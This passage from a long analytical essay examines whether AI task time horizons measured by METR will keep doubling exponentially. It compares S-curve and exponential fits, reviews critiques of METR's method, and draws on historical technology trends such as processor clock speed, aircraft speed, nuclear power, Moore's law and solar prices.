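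An earlier forecast from the group shows how much the assumption can matter. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The best measured model at the time had an 80 percent horizon of about one hour, eleven doublings short of one work-year. At a steady four months each, those doublings would take until late 2029, so the mid-2028 date depends on growth speeding up.

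In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI's own help with research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about twice the historical pace, with anything from 1.3 to three times unsurprising. If the horizon's growth doubled in pace too, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and five years would multiply the horizon by about a billion. The factor would be 740,000 at the low end of the range and 35 trillion at the high end. Horizons that long no longer correspond to any task, and most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the speedup. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

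Ajeya Cotra of METR said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up will last.

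### How earlier forecasts have turned out

METR's March 2025 paper projected that within five years AI could complete software tasks that take people a month. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) put the length at 167 working hours and the date at 2030. Megan Kinniment of METR cautioned that the projection came from controlled tests and did not account for real-world factors or changes in the growth of computing power.

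So far the horizon has grown much faster than the seven-month trend behind that projection. Starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about six and a half hours by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and press accounts put the best models at about 40 hours, six times as long. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was also above the trend. The seven-month trend gives 3.3 hours for that month, and even the low end of METR's interval for the model was 5.3 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months from 40 hours, models would reach month-long tasks around May 2027, two years earlier than on the seven-month trend.

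Many readers in 2025 took the paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study offers little evidence about such systems, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The objection to reading the study as a forecast of general AI still holds, but the seven-month trend is now much weaker evidence against fast forecasts.

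The fastest forecasts for 2025 were too fast. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August of that year, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. Models passed eight hours six months later. A faster-than-exponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027* showed an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's page pointed out. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was then at 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the curve was early by only a few months.

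Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario across many measures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found in February 2026 that quantitative progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75 percent, based on preliminary data. At those rates, progress that the scenario fits into 12 months takes 16 to 18 months. That is a modest error in a forecast of dates, but it compounds in a forecast of size. If a forecast expects 15 doublings in five years and only 65 percent of them happen, the horizon ends up 38 times shorter than predicted. If 75 percent happen, it ends up 13 times shorter.

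Forecasts for the end of 2026 have tended to be too low, as Cotra soon concluded about her own in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of 29 percent to a horizon above 32 hours by the end of the year. One outcome can't show that they were badly calibrated, since things with a 29 percent chance happen fairly often. But they knew the measurements well, and they expected less than press accounts now report.

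Longer-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, went from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. This shows that forecasters changed their minds, but not which date is right, since the question is still unresolved.

Forecasters revised their estimates again after the November report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about two. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, had given a 50 percent chance that before 2029 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. After the report, he and his co-authors all forecast that this would likely happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz also expects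 fast progress, but he puts the chance for 2027 below 50 percent and worries that some people are moving their dates too far at once.

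## Whether the data show an exponential or an S-curve

The five-year totals assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Premise 2 fails if the horizon instead follows an S-curve that levels off too soon, but an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential until shortly before its ceiling.

### Why the two curves look alike at first

On an exponential, a quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. On a logistic S-curve, that percentage shrinks in proportion to how much of the ceiling is left. Let *K* be the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t* the time, counted from the moment at which the exponential would reach *K*. The two curves are

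exponential: *E* = *K* e^(*rt*)

S-curve: *S* = *K* e^(*rt*) / (1 + e^(*rt*))

If *x* = *S*/*K* is the fraction of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached, then 1 − *x* equals 1/(1 + e^(*rt*)), and therefore

*S* = *E* × (1 − *x*)

At every moment, the S-curve lies below the exponential by exactly the fraction *x*. The table shows what this means for a trend that starts with a four-month doubling time.

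| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Doublings left | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 6.6 | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 3.3 | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 1 | – |

If the best models now have a horizon of 40 hours and the ceiling is 400, the horizon is about 10 percent lower than it would be with no ceiling. It could double only 3.3 more times before reaching the ceiling, while premise 2 needs 15 doublings. Nobody could detect a 10 percent gap in METR's data, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even GPT-4's much tighter interval extends by a factor of about two in each direction, which is as large as the gap would be when the horizon reached half the ceiling. Averaging over many models helps less than it might seem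 to, because the early models fall where the exponential and the S-curve are nearly identical.

The S-curve adds the most hours per month at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. After that it still rises, but by less each month.

### The claim that the curve has already bent

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. The paper uses results from METR's original task suite and includes only the 15 models, out of 28, that METR had labelled state of the art. These range from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

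Their first model is a single S-curve whose ceiling, steepness and midpoint minimize the mean squared error in the horizon. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original paper, but dismissed an early plateau because the fitted inflection point was far in the future.

Their second model splits the horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

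"Base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models not trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The inflection point for reasoning is 6 June 2026. On this account, bigger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, then reasoning took over, and growth will level off unless another breakthrough follows.

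Ge and colleagues compare five fits. Judging by the sizes, the horizons are probably in minutes. If so, the square root of each fit's error is its typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
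| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These numbers are weaker evidence for an S-curve than they look. The model with two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero, so its shape can't explain why its error is eight times as large. The likely reason is that Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to the passes and failures on individual tasks, METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, and only the single S-curve was chosen to minimise the error in the table.

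Squared error in minutes also gives the newest models most of the weight. A 10 percent miss on a 150-minute horizon adds 225 to the total, while a miss by a factor of two on a four-minute horizon adds only 16. A curve can therefore score well while fitting most of the seven-year record badly.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they call the error comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ. They also say that multiplying base and reasoning needs further validation, and that two components leave out other sources of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer their model as an alternative, not as a rigorous forecast.

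### How the projected plateau has fared

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On the original suite, tdo lists a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the single S-curve passed between these values at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the data, and the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives its horizon on that suite as 4 hours 50 minutes. This is above the ceiling, so the single S-curve was already too low when the paper appeared in February 2026, although one noisy measurement is not conclusive.

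There is much less doubt that later models exceeded the ceiling. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent when METR enlarged its task suite, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to about five and a half hours. METR then measured horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, a little over seven hours, is above the adjusted ceiling.

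The two-part model deserves a separate test because, until about 3 July 2026, its projection is nearly the same as that of METR's old exponential, which has a seven-month doubling time. The exponential reaches roughly five hours by then. In June 2026 the model's reasoning curve is at half its maximum and its base curve is already past half of its own. Each can less than double from there, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold, to a ceiling below about 20 hours, or 31 after the same 55 percent adjustment. Press accounts of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the best models at about 40 hours.

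That figure has a wide margin of error, but the models of early 2026 had already passed both projections, which gave three to four hours for that period, so the old exponential was also too slow. These results are evidence against a ceiling of 20 or 30 hours, but not against an S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, which would look almost the same as an exponential today.

### Four curves through the same data

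The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses one statistical method to compare four possible curves for AI ability over time. The method draws on exam-scoring theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The curves are a straight line, which means exponential growth when measured in hours; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can accelerate or slow down; and a saturating curve, which has a ceiling.

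The author scores the curves by how well they predict results left out of the fit. On the enlarged suite, the four scores differ by at most about six points in total, which the author treats as a tie. The curves' predicted success rates are also about equally accurate, but their forecasts for the 50 percent horizon are very different.

| Curve for ability | Reaches one month (95% interval) | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
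|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The dates it predicts fit a calendar month of about 730 hours better than a working month of 160. If a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach one calendar month in May 2028. That date lies inside the intervals for all three growing curves, so the newest figure doesn't show which one is right. It also doesn't rule out a ceiling between 40 hours and a month.

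As the author notes, all the intervals are too narrow because the method treats the human task times as exact. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the starting guess for that date, so they contain almost no information about it. The power-law fit did not support a gradual slowdown. This is some evidence against the view that growth has been fading for years, but not against a later ceiling.

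A member of METR's team replied that the other curves would probably fit badly if the author included models back to GPT-2, leaving the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law as the best candidates. When the author added the older models, the gap between the scores shrank to about three points. But no smooth curve fitted the full record well, because progress visibly speeds up around mid-2024. The author wanted to try two straight lines joined near the release of o1, but did not.

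The post also claims that METR overstates 80 percent horizons about tenfold, because hard tasks lower the average success rate at a given length more than easy ones raise it. Correcting for this moves the date when the straight line reaches one-month tasks from February 2029 to October 2030, and the quadratic's date from February 2028 to January 2029. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the post's result comes from including tasks for which METR had only estimated the human times. The author withdrew part of the criticism of METR's method. The dispute affects the curve's starting level more than its shape.

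### When the scale itself bends

A bend in the chart could also come from the tasks. Lewis had warned that measuring ability in hours may exaggerate or understate gains, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the size of this distortion. The two Berkeley statisticians refitted METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that extra length adds little difficulty for AI among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used.

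They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted estimated ability without converting it to hours, the rescaled points were almost identical to METR's. The straight line in the existing chart therefore doesn't depend much on the range between 2 and 30 minutes.

However, METR's earlier suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it can't be used to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with task length beyond that point. If tasks of 100 to 1,000 hours are all about equally hard for AI, horizons will rise sharply once models can do the shorter ones. If difficulty rises steeply with length, the curve will flatten even if models keep improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the present pattern will hold for longer tasks.

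### Every exponential ends, but when?

Nothing physical can keep doubling forever, so growth must eventually slow. Some people reject the forecast for this reason alone, without looking at the data. But premise 2 covers only five years, and we can't infer the ceiling's height from the fact that it exists. With a four-month doubling time, a ceiling ten times higher would delay the slowdown by about 13 months.

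The ceiling would have to be near or below 650 work-years, or 1.3 million hours, to stop the horizon from reaching its full five-year total. If someone thinks the ceiling lies between 100 hours and 100 million hours, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance that it lies below 1.3 million hours is about 69 percent. If the upper end is a trillion hours instead, the chance falls to 41 percent. The chance depends on the assumed range, which can't be inferred from the fact that every exponential ends.

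This reply helps believers less than they might hope, because a ceiling with no known date could still be close. The data can't rule out one at a few hundred hours. Estimating where it lies requires evidence about money, chips and electricity.

Growth could also slow without reaching a plateau, since the time horizon has no built-in maximum. A doubling time that rises to two years may reduce the five-year total nearly as much as a plateau would.

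### Stacked S-curves

A long exponential can consist of many short S-curves. One method improves quickly and levels off, and another takes over before growth stops. If each new method eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, a new method every 13 months would double the horizon every four months on average, and one every two years would double it about every seven months. Fifteen doublings in five years would take four or five such methods, some of which may not exist yet.

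Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all the components grow exponentially. Each one that levels off reduces the overall growth rate, and the product is flat once the last one has levelled off. Such a product can only slow down, whereas METR's trend sped up after 2023. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can speed up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing until developers introduce it, and then multiply what base ability has already achieved.

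They read METR's forecast as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. They grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but say nothing guarantees the next one. If progress comes from dozens of small improvements, a few failures hardly change the total, but if it comes mostly from two or three large ones, such as reasoning, the forecast depends on whether the next one arrives in time.

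OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements of perplexity, which show how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a huge gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next internal model.

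The first part of that record fits the two-part model well, since base ability levelled off while reasoning drove the gains. The second part contradicts it, because a single S-curve that has levelled off can't start climbing again. If the measurements are sound, some new improvement in pretraining must have begun another curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI concedes it had little held-out text to test on. It also may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into units. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but doubts it.

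The start of a new S-curve can also look like a lasting acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could instead show a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the published points and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits them quite well.

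If the horizon's growth changed in the same proportion, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would go through about 24 doublings in five years at 1.63 times the old rate, or about 28 at 1.9 times. The final horizons would differ about seventeenfold, though both rates come from readings of the same graph, and neither reading shows a plateau. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even that evidence might not settle which reading is better.

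### Estimating a trend's remaining life from its age

Someone who can't identify the ceiling or the next method can still forecast from the trend's age, as Alexander does with Lindy's law. The law assumes an observer encounters the trend at a random point in its life, so any fraction of that life is equally likely to have passed.

A trend of age *a* will last another *t* years if less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of its total duration has passed. On this assumption, the chance of that is also *a*/(*a* + *t*), which gives the 58 percent chance of five more years.

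The formula assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful for AI. People tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become impressive, which often takes a long time. If that makes them more likely to ask late in the trend's life, the formula overestimates how much longer the trend will last. It also leaves out everything a forecaster knows besides the trend's age. A firm estimate of how many chips companies can buy in 2029 would be better evidence.

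The result also depends on measuring the trend's age in years. Suppose instead that we measure it in cumulative spending on AI, that this spending doubles every year, and that we are observing the trend at a random point in its lifetime spending. Cumulative spending would have to reach 32 times today's level for the trend to last five more years, and the chance of that is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Years are a reasonable measure if the trend depends on discoveries that arrive at a steady but unknown rate. If it depends on a resource that AI development uses up faster every year, seven years of past growth are much weaker evidence about the next five.

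## Technology trends that stalled and trends that lasted

Engineers extrapolated exponential trends long before METR began measuring AI, so there is a record of how such forecasts turn out. Some trends broke within a few years of a confident forecast, while others continued despite repeated predictions that they would soon slow.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. In February 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger reported in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that the clock speed of the company's leading processors had risen 50-fold in a decade, doubling about every 21 months. He attributed about a 13-fold gain to better manufacturing and a fourfold gain to chip design.

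Forecasters expected clock speeds to keep rising. In December 2000, AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* projected that Intel's new Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. It based this on the gain from Intel's previous processor design, which had started at 150 MHz in 1995 and was heading for almost nine times that speed. A ninefold increase would have taken the Pentium 4 from 1.5 GHz to more than 13 GHz, so the forecast was lower than a direct extrapolation.

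Intel's own forecasts were as high or higher. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported that the company planned 10 GHz processors in five to ten years. In June 2001, Intel announced experimental transistors that would allow speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007 (Intel, 2001), and Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. The company had some reason to be bold, since in 1989 it had forecast that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, and the actual processor was about six times as fast.

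The trend of rising processor clock speeds broke in 2004. That October, Intel dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4 planned for 2005, according to *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans* (Singer, 2004). Faster chips produced too much heat and used too much power, so Intel turned to chips with two cores, or separate processing units. CDRinfo reported that Intel would release a 3.8 GHz version instead and that its president, Paul Otellini, wanted to stop relying on clock speed. Three years earlier, Otellini had told developers that the Pentium 4 design should reach 10 GHz, according to *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001). Today's fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

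The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard set out in 1974. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge a transistor stores per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each has 0.7 times the capacitance, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 of its old value, the product is 2 × 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 1. The chip does more work with no extra heat. If the voltage stays where it is, the product is about 2, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

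Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that a transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and that lowering this threshold exponentially increases the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off. This leakage depends on temperature, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than the basic switches improved, which had helped to increase power per unit area about 30-fold since the mid-1980s. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds a second limit, which is that a transistor's insulating layer leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick. It dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, but Horowitz and colleagues found that voltages had nearly stopped falling several chip generations earlier.

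Dennard had already noted the voltage problem in his original paper. In the talk where he forecast 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger also showed that existing trends would lead to impossible power levels by 2008, and warned that "business as usual" would not work. But the industry had overcome a similar problem before. Clock speeds had flattened in the mid-1980s, then started rising again after chipmakers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that cut a processor's power about tenfold. In 2004 they had no comparable replacement ready.

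### Aircraft speed and nuclear power

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 miles an hour, still the official record for a jet. Speed had doubled about six times in 73 years, or about once every twelve years. If the trend had continued, the record would now be about 40,000 miles an hour, which is more than enough to escape Earth's gravity.

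Planners in the 1960s expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance routes. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971. Airlines bought only 14 of its British-French rival, Concorde, and retired the last of them in 2003. Most passengers today fly at about the same speed as Boeing 707 passengers did in 1958.

Drag was the main obstacle to faster aircraft. It grows roughly with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying twice as fast through the same air needs about eight times the engine power, and drag rises even more steeply near the speed of sound. A jump in fuel prices in 1973 made supersonic flights even more expensive. That year the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms, which closed many of the best routes. Rocket planes had already flown at twice the SR-71's speed and engineers knew how to build faster aircraft, but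 too few customers would pay for them.

This case also shows that forecasts based on a trend's age can be wrong. By 1976 aircraft speeds had been rising for 73 years, so the formula behind Lindy's law implied a 94 percent chance that the rise would last another five years, but it had just ended.

Nuclear power in the United States fell even further short of its forecast. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have roughly 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had about 100. Utilities cancelled many of the reactors they had ordered and, after 1978, ordered no new ones for about three decades.

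Slower growth in demand explains part of the gap. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year. At that rate it would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Weaker demand therefore accounts for roughly a factor of three in the shortfall. The remaining factor of a little over three comes from nuclear plants supplying a smaller share of electricity than planners had expected.

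Cost explains much of nuclear power's smaller share. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of electricity from new American nuclear plants generally doubled or tripled over the period it covers, and that for several decades forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Construction delays, high interest rates and stricter safety rules, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, made plants more expensive.

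A trend can stall because of a physical limit, rising costs or falling demand, and forecasters can watch for different signs of each. Physicists can often identify a limit years ahead, as Dennard did. Rising costs show up in the price of each new plant or aircraft, and the trend can resume if someone finds a cheaper method. Demand can fall for reasons outside the technology, as it did when electricity use slowed. In practice the three overlap. For Intel, a physical limit became an expense it did not want to take on. A spokesman said in 2004 that the company could make a 4 GHz Pentium, but that producing it in high volume would take more resources.

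### Transistor counts and solar modules

Intel's forecast of 10 GHz processors was wrong about clock speed but right about transistor count, although the company had extrapolated both from the same manufacturing improvements. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, the company expected these processors to contain at least 400 million transistors, up from 42 million in the Pentium 4. In 2007 Intel announced dual-core processors with more than 400 million transistors and quad-core ones with more than 800 million.

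Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Gelsinger measured the interval at 1.96 years for Intel's processors up to 2000. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024, which AI companies use to train and run models, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. That is just over twelve doublings from the Pentium 4 of 2000, still about one every two years. Counting both pieces makes the trend look slightly faster, since one piece alone gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. Transistors also became cheaper. Intel put the price of one in 2007 at about a millionth of the 1968 average, which is about 20 halvings in 39 years.

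Computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled because chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once, through multiple cores and specialised circuits. Gelsinger had recommended both in 2001, and had also predicted a processor capable of a trillion operations a second in 2010. By then graphics processors were doing that many calculations at clock speeds of around 1 GHz, a small fraction of the speed he had expected. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) likewise finds that new materials and better designs kept chips improving as their components shrank more slowly.

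Extra cores do little for programs in which each step has to wait for the one before, and such programs have sped up much more slowly since 2004. A forecast of "faster computers" made in 2000 was right for graphics and later for AI, but too optimistic for these programs. AI progress could be similarly uneven. The time horizon might stall while models improve in other ways, or it might keep growing on tasks that suit the current methods while other work improves more slowly.

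The falling price of solar panels is the best-known trend that outlasted predictions of a slowdown. Farmer and Lafond report that panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 the price fell by about 10 percent a year on average. It rose for several years in the 2000s, when materials became expensive, but then started falling again.

Official forecasts of world solar capacity were consistently too low, as Alexander notes in his essay. In 2009, the International Energy Agency forecast that capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, but it passed that figure in 2016. Each fall in the price of solar attracted more buyers, and the larger production lowered the price again, an advantage that nuclear power lacked.

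### The effort behind a steady trend

Steady exponential progress can require a large increase in research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured this increase for Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling every two years. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

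The size of the increase depends on which research is included. The narrowest measure of the whole industry gives a factor of eight, and the broadest gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth, since the company did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

An 18-fold increase over 43 years means that each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce and each doubling had taken 14 percent longer instead, density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 rather than 21 or 22. The doubling time would have grown from two years to almost eight, even with no physical limit involved.

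Chip factories became more expensive too. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, by which the cost of building a chip plant doubles about every four years. At that rate, a plant in 2014 would have cost about 1,700 times as much as one in 1971. The industry could afford this because its sales also grew.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to Bloom and colleagues' framing of their result. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add far more density than the first one did. It argues that needing 25 times as many researchers for that doubling is hardly surprising, and that nobody should expect constant effort to produce constant exponential growth. This is a reasonable complaint about the phrase "harder to find". It also strengthens the warning for forecasters, because it means that steady exponential growth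 usually needs growing effort.

If AI needed the same proportional increase in research effort per doubling as chips did, the 15 doublings in premise 2 would require about 7.5 times today's effort. The chip industry achieved a larger increase, but AI companies would have only five years, so their effort would have to grow by about 50 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent for chips. Nobody knows whether AI does need the same increase per doubling. AI systems could also supply part of the extra effort, which was not possible for most of the history of Moore's law.

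### What larger samples show

Hand-picked cases can't show how often trends last. Two studies instead collected every technology for which they could find suitable data and tested how well simple extrapolation would have worked. Both used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past date and comparing it with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The two best known are a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. Wright's law predicted costs best, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Computer hardware improved faster than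 most of the other technologies, but its trend had a similar shape to theirs.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" found that cost forecasts became less accurate at a predictable rate the further ahead they looked. It measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, the paper forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of two for 2020, or a range of 3 to 12 cents, and a factor of about five for 2030, or 0.4 to 11 cents.

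Farmer and Lafond developed a fuller account of these errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most of their tests used only six years of prices to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. Their model is

log price next year = log price this year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock in this model is permanent. If a shortage raises the price one year, later forecasts start from the higher price rather than assuming a return to the old line. Over *t* years, with an average estimated from *m* yearly changes, the squared error grows in proportion to

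*t* + *t*²/*m*

The *t* term comes from shocks adding up. The *t*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated average change, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. With five yearly changes as data (*m* = 5), *t* + *t*²/*m* is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 10 for a five-year forecast. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is almost three times as large at five years as at one.

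Real errors were larger than this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for these runs, and the corrected formula matched the size of the errors for almost every forecast length. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

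Solar module prices show how wide a five-year forecast band can be. The price in 2013 was 82 cents per watt, and over 33 years of data the natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year. The central forecast after five years is therefore 82 cents × e^(−0.5), or 50 cents. The yearly changes in the logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.15, which the corrected formula multiplies by 3.1 for a five-year forecast, giving 0.47. Two standard deviations either way is a factor of about 2.6, so the 95 percent band for 2018 runs from 19 cents to $1.28. By the same calculation, there was about a one in seven chance that modules would cost more in 2018 than in 2013. Actual prices in 2018 were roughly 25 to 40 cents, inside the band and below the central forecast.

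These studies suggest that extrapolation is more reliable than the stalled cases imply. Farmer and Lafond argue that trends sometimes break, but that the breaks are not so large or common that forecasting becomes impossible. Their forecast errors for 53 technologies include the effects of the breaks that occurred.

However, they chose those technologies by looking at the full record. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten years of data, which excludes technologies that people abandoned early. Both samples therefore probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they would have looked at the time.

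### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

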